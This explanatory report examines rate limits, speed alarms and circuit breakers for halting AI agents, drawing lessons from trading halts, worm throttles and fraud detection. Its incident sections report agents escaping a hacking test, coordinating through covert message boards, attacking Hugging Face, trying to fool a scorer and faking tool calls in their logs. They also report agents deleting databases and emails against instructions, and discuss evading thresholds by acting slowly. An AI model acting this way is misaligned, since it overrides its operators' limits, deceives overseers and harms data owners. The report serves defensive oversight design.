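Suspending an agent between two actions can leave a job in a worse state than finishing it or never starting it. Suppose an agent is moving guests to a new mailing list, and it deletes each guest from the old list before adding them to the new one. If the agent is suspended between those two actions, one guest is on neither list. The software could let the agent finish the change before suspending it, but that would also let a hijacked agent finish what it was doing.

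Dehghantanha advises that a halt should never depend on completing a risky action, and that cleanup should be idempotent, meaning that running it twice has the same effect as running it once. For the mailing lists, a suitable cleanup would put back any guest missing from both lists and leave everyone else alone. The *Singapore Consensus* makes whoever controls the agent's environment responsible for reversing the agent's effects as well as halting it. This could be the company deploying the agent, the platform it runs on, or both. The company and the platform should agree in advance who will reverse the effects, since each could easily assume the other will.

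An agent's information also goes out of date while the agent is paused. An agent that resumes after three hours has a three-hour-old record of who is attending and which room is free, so it needs to read this information again before it acts. Reviewers should be wary of old approvals for the same reason, and Podala Narasimha's expiring approvals partly address this problem.

Jobs the agent has handed to other systems may keep running after the agent is suspended. Dehghantanha notes that attackers can induce an agent to start long-running jobs on a cloud service at the victim's expense. Revoking the agent's credentials won't necessarily stop a job that runs under its own permissions. The operator therefore needs a list of every job the agent has started and a way to cancel each one.

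Resuming an agent can cause a burst of actions. If the gateway queues calls during a suspension instead of refusing them, they may all run when it ends. A token bucket also refills while the agent is idle, so an agent with a burst allowance of 20 can take 20 actions as soon as it resumes. Resuming the agent with an empty bucket prevents this and delays a legitimate agent only slightly.

The reviewer may approve every restart without looking closely. Suppose a breaker trips after 20 actions and a faulty agent works at 300 actions a minute. The agent takes 20 actions in four seconds, waits two minutes for the reviewer to restart it, and does the same again. In an hour it takes about 600 harmful actions, the same as under a rate limit of 10 a minute and far fewer than the 18,000 it would take without the breaker. The suspensions slow the harm, but they don't lead the reviewer to discover the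 fault.

AWS recommends that more than one person authorise a restoration. How much this helps depends on how careful the reviewers are. If two reviewers make mistakes independently, and each would wrongly approve 20% of harmful restarts, both would approve 4%, but that rises to 81% if each would wrongly approve 90%. A limit on restarts is probably more useful when reviewers have stopped paying attention. For example, after the third suspension in a day, the agent could stay off until somebody changes its instructions, tools or permissions.

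An attacker may also trigger a suspension deliberately. Sending a support agent 500 genuine-looking requests in a minute may make it answer fast enough to trip its breaker, leaving customers without answers. Routing dependent work to a fallback, as AWS advises, limits this damage. For some services, lowering the agent's rate may be safer than stopping it completely.

### Trading halts

Financial markets have used automatic suspension for much longer. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have "repeated automated execution throttles". These count how many times the firm has applied a trading strategy. When the count reaches a limit that the firm set in advance, the trading system switches off automatically and stays off "until re-enabled by a designated staff member".

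The rule sets a count with no time window, so it works as a quota that trips a circuit breaker. Unlike a speed alarm, it will eventually stop a slow loop. The drawback is that many AI agents are supposed to repeat the same action. A support agent that answers 1,000 emails a day would reach a limit of 1,000 every day, and the designated staff member would soon learn to switch it back on without thinking.

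The European Commission also requires firms to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every trading venue. To make this possible, a firm must know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. An operator who wants to cancel a suspended agent's queued emails needs the same kind of record. The kill function cannot reverse trades that have already gone through, just as suspending the mailbox agent cannot recall emails that have been delivered.

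Compliance staff must also be able to reach someone with access to the kill function at all times, a sensible requirement given that Knight Capital had no procedure for halting its router. Each year the firm must test its controls, including the throttles, at twice the highest message volume of the previous six months. Agent operators could run similar tests, because suspension software is most likely to be needed when traffic is unusually heavy.

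A companion rule, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), requires trading venues to limit the number of orders each member sends per second. The venue runs this limit separately from the firm's own throttle, so a fault in the firm's software need not disable both. A mail provider's sending limit gives similar protection when an agent's gateway fails. European authorities considered these controls necessary, but the regulations don't show how much harm the controls have prevented.

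A well-known trading pause occurred during the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US share and futures prices collapsed and then largely recovered within minutes. A single firm had set an algorithm to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures based on the S&P 500 share index. Mother Jones (2010) quotes the account in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the two US market regulators, the CFTC and SEC. By 2:45 p.m. the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts, worth some $1.9 billion. At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's automatic "stop logic" paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers showed more interest, and prices stabilised when trading resumed.

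The trigger measured impending harm, not speed. The stop logic is meant to prevent a cascade in which falling prices set off automatic sell orders, which push prices lower still (IFM, 2011). During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trade could go through.

CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, says the pause led to the recovery by giving traders time to supply the missing orders. CME has an interest in that conclusion, but SEC (2010) slides from that May also show the rebound beginning with the stop logic. FOW's trade press article *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee later agreed the pause had worked well, but warned that five seconds might be too short if major news were moving the market. The timing is persuasive evidence that the pause helped, though nobody can know what prices would have done without it.

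A five-second pause would do little on its own to contain an AI agent. In the flash crash, the pause helped because other traders used the time to place orders on the other side. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the selling algorithm carried on until 2:51, by which time the market was rising. When an agent is leaking emails, no other party offsets the leak. At 300 actions a minute, a five-second pause delays 25 actions and prevents none of them unless a person or another program intervenes in that time.

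Traders who expect a trading halt have a reason to trade before it starts, and economists call the resulting rush the magnet effect. A circuit breaker could therefore cause the burst it was meant to stop. An agent's breaker carries a similar risk if an attacker knows the threshold. If the breaker trips at ten emails in a minute, the attacker can have the agent forward the nine most valuable messages at once, or forward nine a minute indefinitely.

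Tomašev and colleagues recommend withholding the details of monitoring systems from agents so that the agents can't game them. Secrecy may not last, because an attacker can learn a threshold by tripping it a few times. A small burst allowance is more dependable, since it limits what an agent can gain by rushing even if the attacker knows every setting.

### Halting many agents at once

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind apply the idea of a trading halt to whole populations of agents. They consider a possible future in which many specialised agents, working together, can do any task that people routinely do. They propose that these agents deal with one another inside a controlled market with its own circuit breakers. A breaker might trip when transactions between agents suddenly become more frequent, one group takes an abnormal share of resources, or agents create new tools unusually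 fast.

The system would in effect limit the agents' aggregate velocity, starting locally with higher transaction costs or rate limits for the fastest agents or for one part of the market. At the highest level of response, it would pause all non-essential activity everywhere. After each halt, the system would send the anomaly for analysis, and full operation would resume once somebody had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

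However, the top-level halt pauses everyone, so if 20 agents out of 10,000 are misbehaving, it also stops the 9,980 that are not. Somebody also has to decide beforehand which activity is essential, and every owner will want their own agents' activity to count. Tomašev and colleagues have not tested the breakers, and they call for prototypes that start with narrow, controllable uses.

They also suggest very small taxes on interactions between agents, modelled on proposals to tax financial transactions. Such a tax would discourage an agent from making thousands of nearly free requests. It would be less effective against a hijacked agent, because the victim pays the tax.

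People might not react fast enough to a surge on this scale, so Tomašev and colleagues consider letting automated overseers interrupt agents. They also want procedures for safely resuming work when an interruption proves unwarranted. Many speed alarms are likely to be false, so these procedures would probably be used more than any other part of the system.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, doubt how much automatic triggers can do. A kill switch that responds to particular events works only if someone has specified those events in advance, but agents in novel situations will often fail in ways nobody foresaw.

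A speed trigger partly answers this objection, because it doesn't depend on why the agent went wrong. But the operator still has to foresee that the harm will be fast and which tools it will involve. The trigger would miss an agent that changes one payment instruction a day, or one that leaks data through a tool the gateway doesn't count. A more general trigger covers more kinds of failure but also stops legitimate work more often.

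Gardhouse and colleagues also point out that a rollback needs a safe state to return to. Last night's backup provides one for the mailing lists, but none exists once an agent has sent a confidential file to a stranger.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of AI systems it classes as high-risk to make it possible for a person to halt the system in a safe state, with a "stop" button or something similar. In a study of the Act, Gardhouse and colleagues consider it naive to assume that this is feasible for agents. They add that the Act puts companies that deploy these systems under little obligation to implement the provider's oversight measures. The high-risk rules will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and many agents fall outside them.

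The EU already requires trading firms' systems to switch themselves off when a strategy has repeated too often, which is faster than relying on a person to press a stop button.

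## What worms, ransomware and card fraud show about speed as a warning

No published study seems to have measured how well speed separates harmful AI agents from harmless ones, but security researchers measured this for computer worms twenty years ago. Ransomware detectors and banks use similar speed-based alarms. None of this is evidence about AI agents, since a worm is a simple program that does the same thing over and over. But these cases help show what must be true of normal and harmful activity before speed can be used to tell them apart.

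A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another with little or no human help. An infected computer tries to connect to many others and copies the worm to any that have the flaw it exploits. Those computers then do the same. *Implementing and testing a virus throttle* (Twycross and Williamson, 2003) cites an early estimate that the Slammer worm infected 75,000 machines in 30 minutes.

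### The virus throttle

Williamson (2002), in *Throttling Viruses*, proposed an automatic limit because worms spread far faster than people can respond. He observed that an infected computer connects to as many different machines as quickly as possible, while a healthy one makes fewer connections, many of them to machines it has contacted recently. The throttle therefore limits only connections to new machines.

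In the version that Twycross and Williamson built, software on each computer checks every outgoing connection request against a list of up to five recent destinations, called the working set. The throttle immediately allows requests to addresses on the list. If an address is new and the list has a free place, the throttle adds it and allows the request. Otherwise the request waits in a delay queue. Once a second, the throttle releases the request at the head of the queue, along with any others for the same address, and that address replaces the oldest one on the list. If nothing is waiting, the throttle drops the oldest address from a full list. These rules allow a burst of five new machines and a sustained rate of one a second.

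The throttle uses the length of the queue as a speed alarm and blocks all further connections when it reaches 100. If a worm tries 20 new machines a second, 20 requests join the queue each second and one leaves, so the queue reaches 100 in about 5.3 seconds. In normal use, the queue rarely held more than a handful of requests. Its length is in effect a cumulative sum (CUSUM) with an allowance of one new machine a second and a threshold of 100.

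Twycross and Williamson tested the throttle on two real worms and on a harmless test worm that they could set to different speeds:

| Worm | Connection attempts a second | Time to stop it | Connections let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test worm | 20 | 5.44 seconds | 5 |
| Test worm | 40 | 2.34 seconds | 2 |
| Test worm | 100 | 0.91 seconds | 1 |
| Nimda | 120 | 0.25 seconds | 1 |
| Slammer | 850 | 0.02 seconds | 0 |

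The test-worm times in the table are close to the calculated times, but the times for the real worms are too short for the stated rates. At 850 attempts a second, Slammer would add only 17 requests to the queue in 0.02 seconds. Slammer and Nimda may have started with a burst of attempts. The paper also gives two rates for Nimda, 120 a second in its table and about 200 in its text. Even at the stated rates, either worm would fill the queue in under a second.

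A worm that tries one new machine a second never fills the queue, so it could contact 3,600 machines in an hour without setting off the alarm. A worm that tries two a second sets off the alarm after about 100 seconds, when it has contacted roughly 100 machines. In both cases, the cap still prevents the worm from contacting more than one new machine a second for long.

Ordinary users hardly noticed the throttle in early trials. Researchers who installed it reported no problems. When Twycross and Williamson replayed recorded traffic from Hewlett-Packard's network through a simulator, most of it passed without delay and the throttle raised no false alarms. They chose to delay requests before blocking any so that a false positive would usually cause only a short wait.

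The throttle protects other computers from the one it runs on, so its effect depends on how many computers have it. Twycross and Williamson released Nimda on a network of 16 machines. Without throttles, it infected all of them in just over 20 minutes on average. Installing throttles on a quarter or half of the machines did not slow the infection. With throttles on three-quarters, Nimda reached only about half the machines in the same time and had not infected all 16 after 70 minutes. With throttles on every machine, the worm could not spread.

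Partial coverage did more to reduce the worm's traffic than to limit its spread. Throttles on a quarter of the machines cut traffic by about a quarter, and throttles on three-quarters cut it to about a tenth of its original level. This makes sense because each throttled machine stops adding traffic, while a few unthrottled ones are enough to keep infecting the rest.

### Throttling on a real network

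*Empirical Analysis of Rate Limiting Mechanisms* (Wong, Bielski and colleagues, 2005) tested Williamson's design on 24 days of recorded traffic from a university department with 1,200 computers. During that period, the Blaster and Welchia worms infected about 100 of the computers, and outgoing connections rose from a normal 500,000 a day to a peak of 11 million.

The throttle delayed about 15% of the traffic from healthy computers, which is more than one might expect from the early trials, but the delays were short. One of these computers made 2,144 connections in three hours, and the throttle delayed 385 of them, none for more than ten seconds. Increasing the working set from four addresses to ten made little difference.

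On infected computers, the throttle usually let less than 1% of the worm's traffic through without delay, but it also held up nearly 90% of the legitimate traffic. In the worst case that Wong and colleagues describe, it dropped 866 of about 1,010 legitimate connections over three hours because the worm had filled the queue. Such disruption may be acceptable on an infected computer, which somebody needs to disconnect and clean anyway.

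The same computer still sent about 10,200 worm connections in those three hours, nearly one a second. In this test, a full queue only made the throttle drop new requests, while those already waiting kept leaving at the permitted rate. Twycross and Williamson's version would have cut the computer off when the queue reached 100. This difference is a good reason to connect a speed alarm to a circuit breaker.

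Wong and colleagues got much better results by limiting only connections made without a domain name system (DNS) lookup. When a person opens a website, the computer normally uses this lookup to find the site's numerical address, but worms that scan for victims usually try numerical addresses directly. The new limit delayed 8 of the healthy computer's 2,144 connections, compared with 385 under Williamson's throttle. On the worst-affected infected computer, it dropped 17% of legitimate connections instead of 86%.

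This is still a velocity limit, but it counts a kind of action that harmless programs rarely take. A worm could evade it by looking up addresses, although Wong and colleagues argue that the extra step would slow the worm considerably.

They also tried applying a single Williamson throttle to the whole department's combined traffic, which requires equipment at only one point. It delayed much more legitimate traffic than separate throttles did, even when no worm was active, because computers with unusual traffic used up the shared allowance. The DNS-based limit worked better on the combined traffic, with error rates of a few per cent. A few busy agents can use up a shared cap in the same way.

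### Bursts and other signals

Normal network traffic can be slow on average but still contain many fast bursts. In *On the Adaptive Real-Time Detection of Fast-Propagating Network Worms*, Jung, Milito and Paxson (2006) analysed traffic inside a medium-sized organisation, where more than 99.5% of computers contacted fewer than 60 different machines in ten minutes. For computers that were not scanning the network, the average gap between new contacts was 39 seconds, yet about 40% of the gaps were shorter than one second. Opening a single web page can cause such short gaps if its images come from several other sites. Jung and colleagues concluded that one new machine a second was an impractical threshold for spotting worms.

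A simple alarm on the last seven new contacts, set at ten a second, would have gone off falsely about 1% of the time, or 118 times in their data. They proposed a test that keeps weighing the evidence until it is strong enough either way. If *s* is the typical rate of new contacts within a normal burst, *f* is the rate expected from a worm, and a computer has made *n* new contacts in *T* seconds, the test calculates:

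*likelihood ratio = (f / s)ⁿ × e^(−(f − s)T)*

The ratio compares how well the two rates explain the contacts. With *s* = 3 and *f* = 20 a second, each new contact multiplies the ratio by about 6.7, and a pause of about 0.11 seconds cancels that increase. The ratio therefore keeps rising only if the computer averages more than about nine new contacts a second. The alarm goes off at a ratio of 99,000. If the ratio falls to 0.01, the detector treats the activity as harmless and starts again. In an example from Jung and colleagues, the detector raises the alarm on the eighth attempt by a worm making 100 new contacts a second, and clears a computer making four a second on its fourth attempt.

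Those thresholds are meant to give a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 per test, but real bursts don't follow the model exactly. Jung and colleagues tried the detector on 137 hours of traffic from the same organisation and 10.5 hours from a small internet provider. Of the 14 computers they wanted it to flag, two had the Code Red II worm and the rest were stand-ins, such as security scanners and programs that index websites. They also tested two other detectors. One was based on failed connections, since a worm that guesses addresses often gets no answer, and the other multiplied the likelihood ratios from the first two. The table adds up the results from both networks.

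| Signal | Targets missed, out of 14 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 2 | 33 |
| Failed connections | 7 | 8 |
| Both combined | 2 | 15 |

Counting failed connections as well as measuring speed more than halved the false alarms without increasing misses. Still, only 12 of the combined detector's 27 alarms were correct. The researchers chose its settings using the same data they tested it on, so it would probably do somewhat worse on a new network.

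Neither signal would catch a worm that has a good list of working addresses and makes no more than a few new contacts a second. Jung and colleagues suggest counting over longer periods, because few uninfected computers would contact 3,600 different machines in an hour.

### Ransomware

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for the key. A detector can count how many files each program changes and suspend any program that changes too many too quickly.

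The threshold largely determines how many files the victim loses. Suppose a detector stops any program that changes 50 files within ten seconds, and the ransomware encrypts 20 a second. The detector stops it after 2.5 seconds, with 50 files encrypted. With a threshold of ten, the victim would lose 40 fewer files, but a photo editor saving a batch of pictures might also trip the detector. If the ransomware encrypts only four files a second, it never reaches 50 in ten seconds and can encrypt 14,400 files in an hour.

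These figures are invented and don't measure how often real detectors succeed. They show why a detector needs other signals, since backups, software updates and file-synchronisation programs can also change many files at once. A detector can check the files' contents. Encrypted data looks random, so a text document whose contents suddenly become random is suspicious. Compressed files look random too, but a program that compresses a folder normally leaves the original files unchanged. The operator can also plant decoy files that no legitimate program has reason to change.

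Decoys and checks on file contents can expose both slow and fast ransomware. If a detector combines these signals with a count of changed files, its overall success rate doesn't show how much the count contributed.

### Card fraud

Banks and payment companies call their speed alarms velocity checks. A check might add up the purchases on one card in ten minutes, the money spent in a day or the different shops used in an hour. If the total is too high, the bank can decline the next payment or ask the cardholder, who can often say within seconds whether she made a purchase.

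Detection also depends on what the bank counts. A thief with 1,000 stolen card numbers may make one small purchase with each to find out which still work. One purchase per card looks normal, but a count for the shop or for the thief's device would show 1,000. Limits on agents' aggregate velocity similarly count the actions of many agents together. Counting purchases would still miss a thief who makes a single expensive one.

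Card-fraud detectors usually combine velocity with many other signals, including the amount, the place and the cardholder's habits. Suppose a detector catches 80 of 100 fraudulent payments, and would catch 76 without its velocity checks at the same false-alarm rate. The checks add four catches, even if they could catch 40 alone, because the other signals already catch most of those 40. Evidence that a velocity check catches a lot of fraud therefore doesn't show that it adds much to the detector.

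### Do the same conditions hold for AI agents?

Speed works best as a warning when normal activity is slow and steady, the harm takes many actions, and acting slowly makes the attack less effective. The scanning worms met these conditions fairly well. Healthy computers seldom needed to contact more than one new machine a second, while Nimda tried over 100. A worm that guesses addresses has to try a great many to find a vulnerable computer, and a slower worm gives people more time to repair computers before it reaches them. Attackers using worms, ransomware and card fraud have all adapted by acting more slowly.

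AI agents don't meet the first condition well, because their normal work comes in fast bursts. A worse problem is that a hijacked agent may be no faster than an uncompromised one. A worm is a separate program that can run far faster than the software people normally use. A hijacked agent is still the same model calling the same tools, and it needs several seconds to choose each action. It can speed up by writing a script or starting other agents, but if it just forwards one email after another, it may be about as fast as any busy agent.

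The worm research suggests counting a narrower kind of action that is rare in normal work. Williamson later designed an email throttle based on the observation that a virus sends messages much faster than a person does, and to different addresses. An operator could try a similar limit on how fast the mailbox agent can write to new recipients.

Copying the design exactly would let some leaks through, however. Suppose the gateway keeps a working set of five recipients and allows one new recipient a minute. If an attacker has the agent forward the whole inbox to a single stranger, the first message adds that address to the working set, and the rest go out without delay. The throttle treats repeated contact as a sign of safety, which is reasonable for worms but wrong for leaks. To catch this kind of leak, the operator would need to count every message to an address that the owner has never written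 to.

The queue might not work as an alarm either. A worm keeps making new requests without waiting for answers, so its requests pile up. An agent that takes one action at a time waits for each tool to reply, so the queue would never hold more than one message. For the alarm to work, the gateway would have to reply immediately that it has queued the message, or measure how long the agent has spent waiting.

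The second condition, that the harm takes many actions, holds for some misuse of agents, such as guessing passwords, sending spam to thousands of people or copying a large database one record at a time. A speed alarm has a reasonable chance of catching these, especially if the agent's ordinary job involves few such actions, but it can't catch an agent that deletes a database with one command.

Whether slowing down is a serious disadvantage depends on why the agent is causing harm. An attacker who wants one confidential contract loses little by waiting an hour for it, but one who wants 10,000 customer records before the company notices loses much more. A malfunctioning agent has no reason to hide, so it won't slow down to avoid an alarm, but it also has no reason to hurry.

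An operator can limit how much an attacker gains by going slowly. An attacker who keeps the mailbox agent at nine emails a minute, to stay below a threshold of ten, can forward 540 in an hour and 12,960 in a day. If the agent's access expires after 30 minutes and the owner has to review its work before renewing access, the attacker gets at most 270 before the review. A quota of 50 emails to unfamiliar addresses would stop the leak in under six minutes at that pace, and going more slowly would not get the attacker any more emails.

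## What agent incidents show about speed as a warning

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Unlike most agent incidents, this one has detailed published counts of the agents' actions. The agents averaged about 2.7 recorded actions a minute, far fewer than a computer worm and almost the same as the 2.6 that developers' ordinary coding agents averaged in TraceLab.

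OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well its models could hack. Each agent had to use a particular software flaw to retrieve a secret string, but some of the tasks were impossible. Agents stuck on those tasks found ways to write to one another and reach the internet, and hundreds went on to attack Hugging Face.

Hugging Face believes the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records.

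### The pace of the attack

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the key passage from Hugging Face's timeline, which covers about 17,600 recovered actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July. An average over nearly 108 hours can hide changes in speed, so the daily totals in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* are more useful. The rates below divide each day's total by the number of minutes the timeline covers that day.

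| Day | Recovered actions | Average per minute | Main activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | 2.9 | Escaping the test and setting up communications |
| 10 July | 1,135 | 0.8 | Looking for ways in |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 5.3 | Breaking in and spreading |
| 12 July | 3,892 | 2.7 | Exploring the internal network |
| 13 July | 1,130 | 1.3 | Copying data and covering tracks |

Even the busiest day averaged less than half of the 12 actions a minute that a single coding agent can manage when none of its tools is slow. Some periods that day were probably much faster, because hundreds of agents switched to the attack within a few hours. If a quarter of the day's actions fell in one hour, that hour averaged 32 a minute, but the daily totals can't show whether this happened.

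The counts may also be incomplete. In the extract skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company says it reconstructed the actions from logs on an outside computer that the agents had taken over, so the counts would miss any action that left no trace there.

### Hundreds of slow agents

Wijk and colleagues found that about 700 agents took part in the attack, which Hugging Face's timeline attributes to a single agent. If they shared the recovered actions equally, each took about 25 in four and a half days. Even if Hugging Face recovered only a tenth of the actions, each agent would have averaged one every 26 minutes. Some agents ran for only part of the period and must have been faster while they were active, but a speed limit on each agent would still have caught very little.

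The agents' messages show the same difference between individual and aggregate velocity. About 1,200 agents used a message board they had improvised inside Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software packages. In the board's first three hours, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages. Together they posted 6.6 a minute, but each agent averaged only about one every eight minutes.

The result also depends on what the operator counts. Agents sent messages by creating folders and writing the text in their names. To send a file, they had to split it across an average of 189 folders. From the evening of 8 July to the end of 13 July, they posted about nine ordinary messages a minute and less than one file a minute, but those files required about 134 new folders a minute.

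Counting everything that all the agents wrote to Artifactory would have revealed much more. OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the program on 6 July. By 20 July, the storage area that contained the message board held about 20 million files and folders, an average gain of roughly 1,000 a minute. After an initial inspection, Wijk and colleagues had the impression that less than 5% of the entries other than messages came from legitimate use. If that is right, the area filled more than 20 times as fast as it would have from legitimate use alone.

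This is good evidence for an alarm on aggregate velocity, particularly one that counts a narrow kind of action, as the best worm detectors did. The alarm would still have needed a baseline free of the abuse. Agents had been leaving one another messages in Artifactory since May, so an alarm trained on June's traffic might have treated the abuse as normal.

Counting by agent would have been harder, because many of OpenAI's research jobs shared one Artifactory login until early July, and the agents later created their message folders without logging in. A limit on the whole service would not have required identifying individual agents. But enforcing it by refusing requests would also have stopped well-behaved agents from installing the software they needed.

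A speed alarm also requires the time of each action. The records Wijk and colleagues received had approximate start and end times for each agent's run, but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told them it could not reconstruct those times within its time and computing constraints. Wijk and colleagues therefore estimated them and checked their method against exact times for 20 tool calls. Operators who want to measure action velocity should record the time of each action from the start.

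Operators should record an agent's actions somewhere the agent can't reach, because an agent that can fake its own log can also fake the velocity calculated from it. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained faked tool calls, where the transcript showed one command but the agent had run another. The fakes that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests.

### What raised the alarm

Two warnings came before the attack on Hugging Face. On 27 June, according to OpenAI's technical report, a security tool detected a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which ones respond. Worm detectors look for similar behaviour. Staff traced the sweep to agents working on ExploitGym and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

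Late on 4 July, a sustained high volume of agent activity made Artifactory unavailable. The investigation found that agents had first gained administrator access on 26 June. The agents' high combined rate of activity did lead people to a serious problem, but only after it had brought down the service.

A cap on total requests would plausibly have prevented the Artifactory outage. But if the cap had slowed the traffic without triggering an alert, OpenAI might not have investigated when it did. An alarm set well below the volume that caused the outage could have prompted the same investigation earlier.

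OpenAI took Artifactory offline, revoked the agents' credentials and fixed the flaw they had used. It restarted its security tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way onto the internet and built a new message board. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders handling the July response had not understood the significance of the first board. A faster alarm would not have given them that understanding. Knight Capital's staff also did not act on warnings they had before the firm's losses began.

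As far as the published accounts show, speed alarms did not expose the intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts, and says that a combination of signals revealed the break-in. Noze reports that several security tools had produced signals, but nobody gave them high enough priority or put them together while the attack was under way. OpenAI began its own investigation on 19 July, after an alert about unusual identity-related calls. By then, the agents had been back on the internet for 11 days.

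The high volume of actions seems to have made Hugging Face's investigation harder. The successful steps were mixed in with thousands of failed ones, and the company had to use AI to reconstruct what had happened. A person reading the log in order would have fallen behind even at 2.7 actions a minute.

Counting failures might have worked better than counting actions. Most of the 17,600 actions failed, according to Fortune (2026). Failed connections also helped Jung and colleagues separate worms from busy computers. Failure counts would probably be more useful to Hugging Face than to OpenAI, because agents working on a difficult hacking test fail constantly even when they follow the rules.

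### Whether a cap would have slowed the attack

The first successful attack on a Hugging Face server came at about 04:40 on 11 July, and the last recovered action came at 14:14 on 13 July, after the company had cut off access, so the intervention delay was about 57.5 hours. The cap used in earlier examples, 10 actions a minute with a burst allowance of 20, would have given a damage bound of about 34,500 actions. The agents took at most 12,700 recovered actions in that time, so the cap would have done little except delay bursts.

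A cap of one action a minute would have allowed about 3,500, a little over a quarter of the recovered total. Hugging Face could have enforced such a cap only by recognising that all the requests came from one attacker, which would have been difficult because the agents used several stolen accounts and more than a hundred disposable web addresses. OpenAI was in a better position because it could have capped all the traffic leaving its own test.

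Slowing the agents might have mattered more than these totals suggest. Hugging Face attributes the agents' success partly to the number of attempts they made, which together explored enough options to find a way in even though many failed. A cap that halved the number of attempts would probably have made the search take longer, although the agents might have chosen their attempts more carefully.

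The extra time could have helped because many of the agents soon stopped. An agent first ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server at about 16:00 on 11 July. Around 01:30 the next morning, a large fraction of the agents on the message board stopped at once, including all 11 that an AI analysis had identified as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why. A cap that delayed the first success by ten hours would have moved it to about 02:00, after those agents had stopped. The remaining agents might still have got in, but there would have been far fewer of them.

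The attack could also have been more destructive. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune that the agent made every destructive call to the company's cloud services as a dry run. An alarm that counted deletion requests would have gone off even though the agent had deleted nothing, and Hugging Face would presumably still have wanted that warning.

### Automation and danger

Speed was much more conspicuous in an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's own Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic's report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, estimates that the AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. At its peak, it made thousands of requests, often several a second. (The announcement originally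 said thousands of requests per second, which Anthropic corrected the next day.)

Two requests a second would be 120 a minute, ten times the pace of one coding agent with no slow tools. The attackers ran several copies of Claude Code together, which would help explain the difference.

Anthropic treats the request rate as evidence that the AI was carrying out the attacks and not just advising human hackers. This is reasonable, because a person can't type several commands a second for long. But the rate shows only that the attackers were using automation. They had told Claude they worked for a security company and were testing clients' defences. A real security company running the same tests with the same software could have worked just as fast.

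How useful speed is as a warning depends on who normally uses the service. On a bank's login page, where most visitors are people, several attempts a second are suspicious. In a service built for coding agents, every session is automated, so signs of automation don't help distinguish safe sessions from unsafe ones. Anthropic says it detected suspicious activity in mid-September 2025, but it does not say that the request rate revealed the attackers.

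SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises defenders to look for machine accounts that behave like "a very fast, very tireless human". In the Hugging Face case, "tireless" fits better than "fast". A person could keep up 2.7 actions a minute for an hour, but not for four and a half days without sleep. An alarm on long periods of unbroken activity would have caught this, but it would also flag every legitimate agent that works overnight.

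### Harm in a few actions

Other incidents involved so few harmful actions that their speed hardly matters. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, or about two in each affected run. A burst allowance small enough to stop two actions would make almost any agent useless.

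A speed alarm could have helped only if the agents in those 10 runs were also unusually fast in the rest of their work. Otherwise, the AISI would have needed a control that detected the unsanctioned actions themselves, such as a list of permitted destinations.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to an online portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In a case like this, the problem is the access itself, and a request counter does not distinguish one successful login from any other request. The operator would do better to keep the agent away from sites it has no reason to visit.

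Coding agents have repeatedly deleted production databases, which hold the live data a business depends on. In July 2025, an agent from Replit, a software-development platform, deleted the database of Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur who was trying the product. He had told it not to change anything without permission. The agent wiped records on more than 1,200 executives with one command. Lemkin later restored the data.

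In early 2026 Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online-course platform DataTalks.Club, described a similar loss. Claude Code ran a single command that told a cloud-management tool to destroy the platform's live systems. This removed the database and its automatic backups. Amazon, which hosted the platform, recovered the data about a day later.

A cap on commands would not have prevented either deletion. In Grigorev's case, the cloud provider could have counted the systems being deleted and paused the deletions after the first few, but this would have helped only if the database wasn't one of those few. It would have been simpler to require his approval before the agent could delete anything from the live platform, and to keep a backup that the agent had no permission to remove.

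### A mass deletion that a cap would have slowed

Some deletions take more than one step. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete, and told it not to act without her approval. According to Yue, her inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its record of the conversation, which removed that instruction. It then started deleting her emails in bulk. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer hosting it.

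A velocity limit would plausibly have saved most of the emails here. If the agent deleted two messages a second and Yue needed three minutes to reach the computer, it would have deleted 360 messages. A burst allowance of five and a cap of five a minute would have limited that to 20. These figures are invented, but the saving would be large for any similar combination of a fast agent and a short delay.

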